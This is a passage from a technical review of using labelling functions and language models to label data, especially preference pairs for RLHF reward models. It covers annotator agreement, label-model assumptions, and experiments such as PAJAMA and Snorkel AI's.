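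The result depended on how the researchers phrased the task. GPT-5.2 did well when they asked it separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. When they asked a single overall question, it flagged 30% of the comments instead of 22% and lost its advantage over human labels. The crowd workers had also barely agreed with one another in a pilot with a single question, which is why Hakimi and colleagues split it in two.

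### Combining models, rules and people

*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets people build labelling functions without programming. A user groups phrases with similar meanings, such as "agree with" and "trust", and sets rules for them. For example, a rule can count a negation followed by a phrase of support, as in "I do not agree with Smith being president", as a vote against Smith.

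DALL then uses active learning, which means choosing the examples that would be most useful for a person to check. It picks those on which a trained classifier is unsure, the functions disagree, or every function abstains. A language model suggests labels for these examples, adds phrases to the groups and proposes new functions, and the user decides what to accept.

In a study with 36 participants, Li and colleagues compared DALL with Snorkel, with a hand-labelling tool and with automatic labelling by GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 370 restaurant reviews, DALL was clearly more accurate than Snorkel and about as accurate as the other two. On 10,000 tweets, it reached 85% accuracy in much less time than the alternatives. A second study with 18 people found that active learning and the language model's suggestions each improved accuracy. Both groups were small, and all the participants had a background in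 computer science, although DALL is meant for people who can't program. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, so the study doesn't show whether DALL is still worth using instead of direct labelling by a current model.

*Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP* (Honnibal, 2026) describes a workflow that uses language models both to vote on labels and to write rules. The task is named entity recognition (NER), marking the names of people, companies, products and so on in a text. Honnibal's company, Explosion, sells annotation software, and the post promotes the company's own platform.

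A coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, manages the process. It has three to five open-weight models mark the names in each text, then uses a version of Dawid and Skene's method to merge their output. It also writes rules and lists of known terms, which count as another annotator. People answer yes-or-no questions about doubtful cases, the agent merges everything again, and people review any cases that are still uncertain.

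Honnibal tested the workflow on two small collections, one of news articles and one of posts from the technology forum Hacker News. Before any human review, the merged labels tied with those of GPT 5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, on one collection and beat them on the other, at a twenty-fifth of the running cost. After 10 to 20 minutes of human work, the merged labels had 50% to 60% fewer errors than GPT 5.6 Sol's. However, GPT 5.6 Sol's labels had no human corrections, and a few minutes spent correcting the least certain ones might also have removed many errors. Honnibal says this way of merging labels can have mixed results without any hand labels, and recommends making some.

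### Cost, privacy and checking

No study compares all three arrangements on the same tasks, so the table is a judgment from the separate results.

| | Prompted functions | Generated functions | Direct labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Grows with examples times prompts | One-off, then almost free | Grows with the number of examples |
| Speed on large datasets | Slowest | Milliseconds per example | Depends on the model |
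| Text sent to the model | All of it | A task description and perhaps a few examples | All of it |
| Ease of checking | Readable questions, opaque answers | Readable code with repeatable results | Opaque |
| Accuracy | Depends on the questions | Good where certain words give the answer away | Close to careful people on many tasks |

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports prices for direct labelling from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction, so a million labels could cost anywhere from $20 to $280,000. Putting many texts into one prompt lowers the price, by 80% according to the title of *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026). Hakimi and colleagues paid a tenth of a cent per label. At that price, a million labels cost about $1,000, which is probably less than it costs to have an expert write and test functions.

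A team with even more data can have a language model label a sample and then train a small classifier on it to label the rest, as Hakimi and colleagues did. This removes much of the financial reason to use generated functions. One legal obstacle is that most commercial providers, according to Honnibal, prohibit customers from using their models to create training data for smaller ones, though OpenAI currently allows it for tasks like named entity recognition.

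Privacy is a better reason to generate functions. A hospital could describe its task to a commercial model, get code back and run it on patient records that never leave the building. It could instead run a language model locally, but the model's quality would then depend on the hardware. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), a small local model's agreement with human annotators had a kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.53, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for larger models. It also took 38 hours to annotate 64 transcripts that the larger models finished in 10 to 30 minutes. But in the TikTok study, a much larger open-weight model running on local hardware produced labels at least as useful for training as the human ones.

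Generated code is also easier to inspect, because a reader can find the line that caused a wrong label. It is less clear whether this leads to better labels. Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of correcting their programs after finding errors, and none improved agreement on new passages. They didn't measure how well people could read and check the code.

### Why functions from one model share mistakes

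Functions written by one model reflect the same training data and usually the same prompt, so they tend to rely on the same words and assumptions. One of the search queries was about the meaning of cold bridging (heat escaping through gaps in a building's insulation). A relevant passage describes anything in a wall that isn't insulation as a bridge. All the generated programs searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge", so they all missed this passage. Agichtein and colleagues also found almost no benefit from using more than three programs per query.

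A label model can make this worse, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. When EXPONA used 40 functions of each kind instead of 20 on a dataset of voice-assistant requests, coverage rose but label quality fell. The EXPONA paper suggests that correlated or poor functions can create a "spurious consensus". On the same dataset, Fu and colleagues' method, which assumes independent errors, led to an end-model F1 score of 49.0, compared with 61.8 for majority vote. The language model isn't the only source of correlated errors, since EXPONA's classifiers also learn from overlapping sets of hand labels.

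Using several different models should help, but it doesn't make their errors independent. In the political science study, the models disagreed mostly on the same ambiguous texts, which suggests that their mistakes are concentrated in those texts too. In 2023, Su and colleagues proposed using the similarity between prompts to estimate which prompted functions depend on each other.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending people the texts on which models disagree, and DALL and Explosion's workflow direct people to uncertain cases. This uses limited time well, but it can miss errors like the one on cold bridging, where all the programs agreed. Sonnet, which read the passage directly, gave it a 2, as NIST's assessors did. A team can find such errors by having a person or a language model check a random sample of the labels, including those on which every function agrees.

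## Why is a preference harder to capture in rules than a category?

For RLHF, a labelling function would have to vote on which of two answers is better, instead of sorting examples into categories. Such tasks are hard to code partly because people tend to use RLHF where rules are hard to write. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that they can easily express by choosing but can't easily turn into rules. To collect Anthropic's HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless) dataset, they had crowd workers chat with a language model and pick one of two possible answers at each turn.

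Preferences differ from categories in several ways that could get in the way of labelling functions, and some matter much more than others.

### The evidence is often outside the text

A labelling function for a category can often rely on a few words, such as "causes" between the names of a chemical and a disease, whatever the rest of the paper is about. Much of the evidence for which of two answers a person will prefer lies outside the answers, in the facts, the prompt or the reader.

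*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF. A user asks what year Nebraska joined the United States. One answer is "1867", which is correct, and the other is "What year?" A label model that combined rules about surface features, such as length and vocabulary, chose "What year?"

Bai and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer apologises for not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other is long and fluent and cites a government website, but it gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The total is 538. The researchers rated the honest apology as better, but their reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. Crowd workers missed errors too, and often preferred answers with links that didn't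 work, though a program could have checked the links.

The same feature can make an answer better or worse, depending on the prompt. Detail is usually good in an answer about filling in a tax form and bad in one about robbing a bank. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A simple rule's overall accuracy can hide this problem. About 73% of their comparisons were about helpfulness, so if a rule that prefers longer answers were right on 56% of those and 43% of the rest, it would be right on 52% overall. A labelling function could abstain when the prompt looks harmful, so some of the difficulty comes from crude rules rather than from preferences themselves.

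Which answer is better also depends on the reader. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to facts about the person and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions to use those facts where relevant, people preferred the personal answer 38.7% of the time, preferred the impersonal one 41.9% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time. A labelling function that always voted for the personal answer would be right on only 48% of the pairs where people had a preference.

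Some categories have the same problem. On a task about chemicals and proteins, even the functions that Zhang and colleagues rewrote gave the right label to only 63% of the examples they covered. But that is far above chance, because the task has ten classes. With only two answers, chance is 50%, and a rule that misses most of what matters scores close to that.

### The label belongs to the pair

A spam comment is spam whichever comment appears next to it, but an answer can win one comparison and lose the next. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives the standard formula for turning such comparisons into scores, which Bradley and Terry introduced in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

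P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))],

where σ is the same function that turns a weighted vote into a probability in the label model. Training a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

How often one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the middle one beats the worst 73% of the time and loses to the best 73% of the time.

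A labelling function can compare two answers by measuring something about each, such as its length, and voting for the one with more of it. The label is then "first answer" or "second answer", so a preference pair is an ordinary two-class example and the label model works as before.

With preferences, a labelling function's accuracy depends on which answers it has to compare. If two answers' scores differ by only 0.1, people choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time, and no rule can predict the choice more reliably than that. Close pairs should become more common as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both answers had high scores, and they give the similarity of the scores as one reason.

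Whether a cue counts for or against an answer can also depend on which model wrote it. In the memory experiment, excluding ties, people preferred the personal answer 56% of the time when GPT-5.2 wrote both answers and 34% of the time when Gemini-3.1-Pro did. A team would therefore have to keep rechecking its labelling functions as the model in training changed.

### How often do people agree?

A label model assumes that each example has one true label, which the labelling functions predict with some errors. People often disagree about which answer is better, so a preference pair may not have a single true label.

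*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports how often labellers agreed with one another, both among the people who labelled the training data and among a second group who did not. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports how often crowd workers agreed when they gave one overall preference per pair. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with "no preference" as a third option. Ten people in the memory experiment also judged some of their pairs again after three days.

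| Who made the choices | Same choice |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 73% |
| InstructGPT, second group | 77% |
| *Safe RLHF*, crowd workers | 62% |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic researchers and crowd workers | 63% |
| HH-RLHF, graduate students (three options) | 59% |
| Memory experiment, same person three days later | 68% |

Guessing would give 50% with two options and about 36% with the students' three. The last figure is the most striking because it compares people's choices only with their own earlier ones. However, it comes from only 75 comparisons and counts a switch to "about the same" as a change of mind. People repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones.

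A label model can handle disagreement, since Dawid and Skene designed their method for observers who make mistakes. If two people each pick the better of two answers with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then implies that each is right about 75% of the time, which would be respectable for a labelling function, but this calculation assumes that one answer is truly better.

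### Errors or differences of opinion?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that annotators chose different answers for 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes, and a pair could have more than one.

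| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer is 356 words long and lists things to consider, while the second explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two people can prefer different answers without either making a mistake. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotation errors, though they agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

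If half of all readers want short answers and half want long ones, a function that votes for short answers is right for half of them, and the opposite function is right for the other half. The label model can't represent this split because it has only one hidden label for each pair of answers. It must treat one function as accurate and the other as worse than chance, or both as no better than chance. A probabilistic label of 60% could in principle stand for a 60–40 split among readers, but the label model computes it from the estimated accuracy of the functions, so it doesn't measure how opinion is divided.

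Reward models also have trouble representing disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every individual vote.

Majority opinion may not produce a consistent order, even when each reader is consistent. Suppose three readers rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match the majority on all three pairs.

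Other evidence suggests that many pairs have an answer that careful annotators can find. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for about 40,000 comparisons, compared with 0.27 for MultiPref. The team hired specialists for technical prompts, but filtering also raised the agreement. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgments that were closest together, then dropped the pair if even those differed widely.

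This sort of filtering can create agreement. If five people choose between two answers, at least three must make the same choice, even if they all choose at random. HelpSteer3's annotators also rated how much better the answer was, so agreement wasn't automatic, but the kappa still overstates how much people agreed before filtering. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that, in an earlier dataset, keeping only the three closest of up to five ratings raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71.

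Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether some pairs of answers are inherently ambiguous. Their students compared the two answers directly and, at another time, rated each one separately from 1 to 5. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. They conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends mostly on the annotators and how the question is put. Some of the mismatch is probably chance, since only two students judged each pair. But even a single student's choice matched their own ratings only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as a match for anything.

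I think a usable majority view exists for many pairs of responses. The lack of a single right answer seems most serious for style, which is unfortunately what simple rules measure.

### Rules that barely beat a coin toss

In Hauptvogel and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF, a rule that selects the longer answer was 52.36% accurate, and one that selects the harder-to-read answer was 52.74% accurate. The 2016 theorem assumed accuracies between 80% and 90%.

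A back-of-the-envelope calculation, which doesn't come from any of the papers, shows what this means for a label model. On the rescaled measure, where 0 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, the two rules score 0.0472 and 0.0548. If their errors were independent, the average product of their votes would be

0.0472 × 0.0548 ≈ 0.0026.

In other words, they would agree on 50.13% of the pairs instead of 50%. With N pairs, the standard error of this average is about 1/√N, so telling it from zero at two standard errors takes

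N ≈ (2/0.0026)² ≈ 600,000 pairs.

HH-RLHF has about 169,000 pairs, and the rules abstain on some of them. Even if both rules voted on every pair, the measured product would be negative about one time in seven, suggesting that one of the rules is worse than chance. For two rules that are each 80% accurate, about 30 examples would be enough.

The figure of 600,000 is sensitive to errors in the human labels. If those labels are right only 75% of the time, as the 63% agreement rate would imply, the rules are about 55% accurate against the truth, and 40,000 pairs would be enough. The rules also did better on other datasets. On MT-Bench, a set of about 3,300 comparisons made mostly by graduate students, the length rule was 70% accurate and the readability rule 60%, which reduces the number of pairs needed to about 570. But even an accurate length rule may teach the model the wrong thing. Lambert's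 *Preference Data* lists verbosity among the biases that can pass from preference data into the finished model.

Correlated errors are a more serious problem because more data doesn't fix them. Long answers repeat common words, so they tend to have low lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total). They also have more room for numbers, headings and lists. So rules that favour length, low diversity and numbers will often agree because all three favour long answers.

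Suppose any two of these three rules agree on 60% of the pairs. The average product of two rules' votes is 0.2, at least 40 times what their accuracies on HH-RLHF alone would produce. The triplet formula gives a² = 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.2, so a is about 0.45. The estimated accuracy is therefore 72%, although the rules' measured accuracies are between 52% and 54%.

A label model that allowed for these correlations would avoid the overestimate, but would have very little agreement left to estimate accuracy from. Hand labels would work for estimating accuracy, but a team would need about 1,800 of them just to show, at two standard errors, that the length rule beats chance on HH-RLHF.

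### Rankings and narrow preferences

In *Universalizing Weak Supervision*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2021) extended the mathematics of label models from categories to rankings of any length. Their method turns each ranking into a list of +1 and −1 votes, one for each pair of items, so a ranking of five films becomes ten votes. It estimates each function's accuracy from how well its votes agree with those of the other functions, then picks the ranking closest to all the functions' rankings, giving more weight to the more accurate functions.

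Shin and colleagues proved that, if errors are independent and some other conditions hold, the estimates approach the true values as the data grows. In the general case, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The guarantee for rankings also requires θ > 4 ln 2, where θ measures a function's reliability. For a ranking of just two answers, the odds of getting the order wrong are e^(−θ), so the function must order them correctly more than 94% of the time.

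The method can still work when the conditions don't hold exactly. In one experiment, the task was to rank films by their average rating on one website, and the functions used ratings from three others. The end model put 22.7% of pairs in the wrong order, about the same as a model trained on all the true rankings (22.8%). Shin and colleagues then added three poor functions, such as ranking films by revenue or popularity. The error rose to 25.0% with majority vote and 24.4% with the label model, so weighting the functions prevented less than a third of the increase.

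Preferences are hard to capture in rules because the available functions vote poorly, not because of the form of the label. The good functions in this experiment were other people's ratings of the same films, while the poor ones were simple cues. Nobody has rated a chatbot's new answers yet, so a team that wants to label them by rule has mostly simple cues to work with.

Labelling functions can vote well on some narrow preferences. Code can check whether an answer follows a formatting instruction, as with the goldfish poem. Lambert's lecture describes making the pairs by running a prompt with and without the instruction, then marking the answer that follows the instruction as preferred. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language, which a program can also detect. A program could just as easily check a company's rule that its assistant must include a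 certain warning. But for a story, Wang and colleagues name creativity, pace and plot as qualities that are hard to verify.

People also agree more on narrower questions. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement rose from 62% for an overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety when crowd workers judged the two separately.

A preference can be broken into narrower questions, but each question still needs a weight. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model uses pairs of answers that people have labelled to draft about a dozen criteria, such as whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. A regression then fits the weights to people's choices. On 291 pairs with a strong preference, this method predicted the preferred answer 72.8% of the time, close to the 74% rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences. A language model that judged the pairs directly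 was right 59.6% of the time. The criteria are much better than rules about length, but their weights come from human choices rather than from how often the criteria agree with each other.

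## What happened when functions were used to label preferences?

Rules that barely beat chance might still be useful if a label model could combine enough of them. Hauptvogel and colleagues tested this in 2024 with handwritten rules. Other teams have ranked answers by which model wrote them, or had a language model write the rules. The later results look much better, but the highest scores are on pairs where a language model also chose the better answer.

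### Hand-written rules

Hauptvogel and colleagues looked for features that tended to go with the preferred answer in four datasets of preference pairs. They turned these features into labelling functions based on length, readability, vocabulary, numbers, sentiment and keywords, and used a label model to merge the functions' votes. They then trained reward models on some of the original labels, either alone or together with merged labels for other pairs.

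On HH-RLHF, where people had picked the better answer, no rule was more than 60% accurate. The merged labels were 53% accurate, barely more than the length rule alone at 52.4%. Adding them didn't help the reward model when it had 7,000 or more original labels. When it had only 1,448, less than 1% of the dataset, they raised its score by about one point.

Roughly 280 labels that are right 53% of the time carry as much information as one that is always right. In the simplest case, the information in a two-way label grows with the square of its accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is always right. On that scale, 53% becomes 0.06. Even this estimate assumes that the errors are random, but here they were not, because the rules measured only the surface of the text. The label model ranked "What year?" above "1867" as an answer to the Nebraska question for that reason. A reward model trained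 on many labels like that can learn the rules' biases along with whatever they get right.

The labelling functions did better on a dataset labelled by GPT-4 and on MT-Bench, which people labelled. For MT-Bench, a language model wrote new answers and the functions labelled the new pairs. Adding these pairs to the training data raised the reward model's F1 score from 71.2 to 78.2. The test set had only 386 pairs, so the gain amounts to roughly 27 pairs, and the true gain could plausibly be several points smaller or larger.

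Hauptvogel and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of these reward models. The study therefore doesn't show whether an assistant would improve.

### Ranking answers by their source

A labelling function can rank answers by where they came from, without analysing their text. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, assumed that a larger model usually writes a better answer than a smaller one, and that more and better examples in the prompt also help. They had five versions of Meta's LLaMA model answer each of 10,000 prompts, then ranked the answers on that assumption. The version with 30 billion parameters and the best examples came first, and the one with 7 billion parameters and a single example came last.

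The assumption was often wrong for individual answers, and the errors made reward model training unstable. Kim and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs by throwing out answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and restricting how short a winning answer could be. They also trained a second reward model on 20,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers, and kept a pair only if this model agreed with the ranking. Five answers to each prompt could have given 100,000 pairs, but 13,000 were left after filtering. Nobody labelled pairs for the project, but the Stack Exchange votes brought some human preferences into the data.

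This team, unlike Hauptvogel and colleagues, went on to train a policy. The team first used the reward model to select the best of several answers for a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate, then used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. On 80 test questions, human judges preferred the finished model to Alpaca, which was trained on InstructGPT's output, 55% of the time, and to Dolly-v2, which was trained on human-written examples, more than 58% of the time.

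The benefit of reinforcement learning itself is less clear. The final model beat the version from before that step on 30 questions, lost on 21 and tied on the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The method also needs answers from models of visibly different quality. In most RLHF, the policy writes both answers, so a labelling function can't rank them by which model wrote them.

### Putting the criteria in order

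Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a method called HERON in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*. An expert ranks factors by importance, and a program compares two results on the most important factor first. If the results differ by more than a set margin, usually one standard deviation, that factor decides the label. Otherwise the program moves to the next factor, and it discards the pair if no factor separates the two.

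This resembles the fixed ordering of functions that Ratner and colleagues used before 2016 and then replaced with the label model. The method worked well for controlling simulated traffic lights, where queue length came first and average waiting time second. Policies trained this way outperformed those trained on a weighted sum of the factors, and even outperformed a policy trained directly on the formula that Bukharin and colleagues used to score all the policies.

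Traffic is easier to label than conversation, though, because the simulator measures each factor exactly. For language models, the factors were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the ratings for each came from existing public datasets. HERON automated the step of combining those ratings into a preference, but not the work of judging whether an answer was correct or helpful, which is where rules about text usually fail.

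### Snorkel AI's experiments

Snorkel AI, a company that grew out of the Stanford project, has reported more favourable results for its own technology. Its *How we built better GenAI with programmatic data development* (2023) describes a model that separates good answers from bad ones. The model's inputs included how long the answer was, how predictable its wording was, and how similar it was to the question. User ratings and the company's own judgments determined which answers counted as good.

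The company used this model to filter about 18,000 human-written training examples down to about 9,000. Annotators compared examples from both sets with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They preferred the human-written answer 37.8% of the time in the original set and 46.7% of the time in the filtered set. Two developers did the filtering in a day. Filtering is easier than labelling preference pairs, because the developers could discard half the data, and a filter is useful if it removes more bad answers than good ones.

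In *Programmatically scaling human preferences and alignment in GenAI*, Tran (2024) used the quality model to rank a language model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The developers then trained the language model on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the preferred answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The language model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model picks the better answer, rose from 77.8 to 85.2. When a reward model from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, ranked the answers instead, the score was 83.3.

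That is one of the few cases where a policy was trained on preferences derived from labelling functions, and the labels compared well with an existing alternative. However, AlpacaEval was biased towards long answers. Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024) reports that another of the company's models dropped from 34.9 to 30.0 when the test began to adjust for length. Tran's quality model used length as an input, and the 85.2 is not adjusted for length, so some of the gain may have come from longer answers.

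Snorkel AI's team ranked the leaderboard model's answers with PairRM, an off-the-shelf reward model (Snorkel AI, 2024), so its leaderboard result isn't evidence for labelling functions.

The company's later method is better suited to programmatic labelling. Snorkel AI's *Walking safely before building flying saucer seatbelts* starts from a written company policy, such as a rule that financial analysts mustn't share information with some clients and not others. Programs fill in templates to produce requests that break the rule and requests that don't, along with justifications. The developers know which kind of request each template produces, so they know which answer the model should prefer.

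In the company's test, a financial chatbot trained this way properly handled 99% of non-compliant requests, 20.7 points more than an off-the-shelf alternative. An insurance assistant rejected 98% of invalid claims, a gain of 12.3 points. Each took less than five hours to develop. These are a vendor's figures on its own tasks, but the idea is sound for preferences that somebody can state as a rule. It wouldn't help choose the better of two stories.

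### PAJAMA: programs as judges

Hauptvogel and colleagues had to think of every rule themselves. A language model can write far more of them, as ScriptoriumWS had shown for ordinary classification. Three of that system's developers, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), then applied the idea to preferences in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4o write programs that each score an answer, and named the system PAJAMA ("Program-As-a-Judge for Automated Model Assessment").

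The programs cover structure, relevance, readability, bias, factuality and safety. One counts lines that look like list items, and another measures lexical diversity. Others count the important words the answer shares with the question, or use a small pretrained classifier to detect hate speech. Each program votes for the answer it scores higher, and Snorkel's label model combines the votes.

Writing 52 programs cost $0.053. Labelling the 55,751 pairs in JudgeLM, one of the three datasets, with GPT-4o would have cost an estimated $133. On another dataset, Prometheus, accuracy rose from about 59% with three programs to 82.2% with all 52, about five points higher than majority vote. GPT-4 had supplied the reference labels used to measure accuracy.

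The researchers then trained small reward models on the programs' labels, and these usually scored lower than reward models trained on a language model's labels. With JudgeLM's training pairs, they scored 72.8% on held-out pairs from the same dataset, compared with 82.9% when GPT-4 supplied the labels. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, they scored 45.7%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 73.7% with GPT-4's labels.

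The programs scored higher on RewardBench's hard chat questions with two of the three training datasets. They scored 57.4% against 48.7% with JudgeLM and 40.6% against 38.4% with Prometheus, but 31.9% against 42.4% with PandaLM. Only one of the six scores is above 50%, so this is weak evidence that the programs captured something GPT-4 had missed.

### The 2026 version

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) rebuilt the system with a stronger language model and more use of labelled data. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 candidate programs for each dataset. Each prompt contained ten labelled examples and one of ten rubrics, for qualities such as relevance, completeness, logical coherence and density of evidence. A program for logical coherence, for instance, checks how much the vocabulary shifts from one part of an answer to the next, and deducts points for signs of contradiction or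 an unfinished ending.

In this version, a program could abstain when the two answers had similar scores. Huang and colleagues used a set of labelled validation pairs to choose each program's threshold for abstaining and to discard programs that did worse than chance. They kept the best 8 to 21 programs. A label model merged the votes, and the system guessed if every program abstained.

Across five datasets, the programs chose the preferred answer 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. This average combines datasets whose reference labels came from different sources. The table also includes Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model that runs on a single graphics card.

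| Dataset | Who picked the better answer | Pairs tested | Programs | GPT-5 Thinking | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 5,000 | 88.8% | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 5,000 | 81.1% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| Preference-700K | People and language models | 5,000 | 67.8% | 72.1% | 68.4% |
| MultiPref | Majority of four people | 1,700 | 72.2% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| PandaLM | People | 894 | 70.4% | 82.6% | 79.8% |

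The average gives every pair equal weight, so the two datasets that GPT-4 labelled make up 57% of it. The programs were 85.0% accurate on those two datasets and 71.6% accurate on the two that people labelled.

Huang and colleagues defend GPT-4's labels by arguing that they closely match human judgments in both datasets. JudgeLM, for example, reports more than 90% agreement with human grades. That makes the labels reasonable for many purposes, but a program can match GPT-4's preferences without matching people's equally well. The 2024 rules also did better on a dataset that GPT-4 labelled than on HH-RLHF.

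The drop is only partly due to the programs. GPT-5 Thinking fell even further, to 73.3% on the human-labelled pairs, which suggests that people's choices there are less predictable. The programs beat it on MultiPref, possibly because the annotators cared about length and formatting, the most common causes of disagreement in that dataset, and programs measure both directly.

These scores also leave out the hardest pairs. Huang and colleagues removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, because accuracy on those would mostly reflect noise in the labels. Removing them is fair for comparing judges, but a team labelling new pairs wouldn't know which ones to remove.

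Gemma 3 4B was more accurate than the programs on all five datasets, though only narrowly on MultiPref and Preference-700K. It was also slower, labelling about 30 pairs per second while the programs labelled 439. At those rates, 20,000 pairs would take Gemma about 11 minutes and the programs less than one. Speed is therefore a good reason to use programs on a constant stream of answers, but not to label a training set of ordinary size.

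### Sending the difficult pairs to a language model

When the label model's probability is close to 50%, PAJAMA can send the pair to a language model instead of relying on the programs. With OLMo-2 7B, another small open-weight model, this worked better than either method alone. The language model by itself was 75.0% accurate over the five datasets. When it judged only the least certain third of the pairs, accuracy was 80.0%, and the system ran almost three times as fast.

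With a better judge, the programs save time but reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 87.7% when Qwen2.5 14B judged every pair and 84.8% when it judged only 42% of them. Huang and colleagues calculated that accuracy would be much higher if the system could send the judge only the pairs that the programs got wrong, so the label model's confidence evidently misses many of the errors. One would expect this when several programs reward the same surface feature and agree on the wrong answer.

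### How much hand labelling did the programs need?

Each dataset had 500 labelled validation pairs, except MultiPref, which had 170. This is far fewer than a reward model normally needs, but the original idea of a label model was to work without any labelled data, learning which labelling functions to trust from their agreement alone.

The labelled pairs used to choose programs seem to matter a lot. When Huang and colleagues merged 50 programs at random, without the selection step or the filter that removes near-duplicates, average accuracy was 71.4%. The selected programs averaged 76.1% if each dataset counts equally, or 78.1% if each pair does. Choosing programs, mostly by testing them on labelled pairs, therefore added about five to seven points.

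The paper also reports that accuracy hardly changed when the validation set was cut to 5% of its size, or 25 pairs for most datasets. But this test used the smaller set only to fit the label model, and kept the programs already selected with the full set. It shows that the final weighting needs few examples, not that 25 labelled pairs would be enough to find good programs. A program that is right 60% of the time would be very hard to assess reliably on 25 pairs.

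PandaLM is an exception because GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled its validation pairs, while people labelled the test pairs. The programs matched 70.4% of the human choices without using any human labels from that dataset. A team could use AI feedback to select programs, at the risk of choosing ones that match the language model's preferences rather than people's.

The programs' accuracy also depends on the quality of the language model that writes them. On JudgeLM, programs written by GPT-4o were 72.8% accurate, compared with 81.1% for those written by Opus 4.6. Removing the rubrics from Opus's prompts lowered accuracy by 14.5 points on JudgeLM and 5.1 points on MultiPref, but slightly raised it on PandaLM. Without rubrics, most of the programs repeated the same logic.

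### Did the programs train better reward models?

In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4's labels usually produced the better reward model, but Huang and colleagues reported the opposite in 2026. They took 20,000 pairs each from Prometheus and JudgeLM and trained a Qwen2.5 3B model on either GPT-4's labels or the programs' labels. With the Prometheus pairs, the model trained on the programs' labels averaged 55.8% on RewardBench, compared with 52.2% for the model trained on GPT-4's labels. With the JudgeLM pairs, the averages were 61.6% and 57.5%. The programs cost about $7 per dataset, while GPT-4's labels would have cost about $300 to $360.

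The programs were clearly cheaper. But all four averages are close to the 50% that guessing would give, and comparing the two papers raises doubts about the baseline.

| Training pairs | Labels from | Chat, 2025 | Chat, 2026 | Hard chat, 2025 | Hard chat, 2026 | Reasoning, 2025 | Reasoning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Programs | 75.0 | 79.3 | 40.6 | 30.0 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
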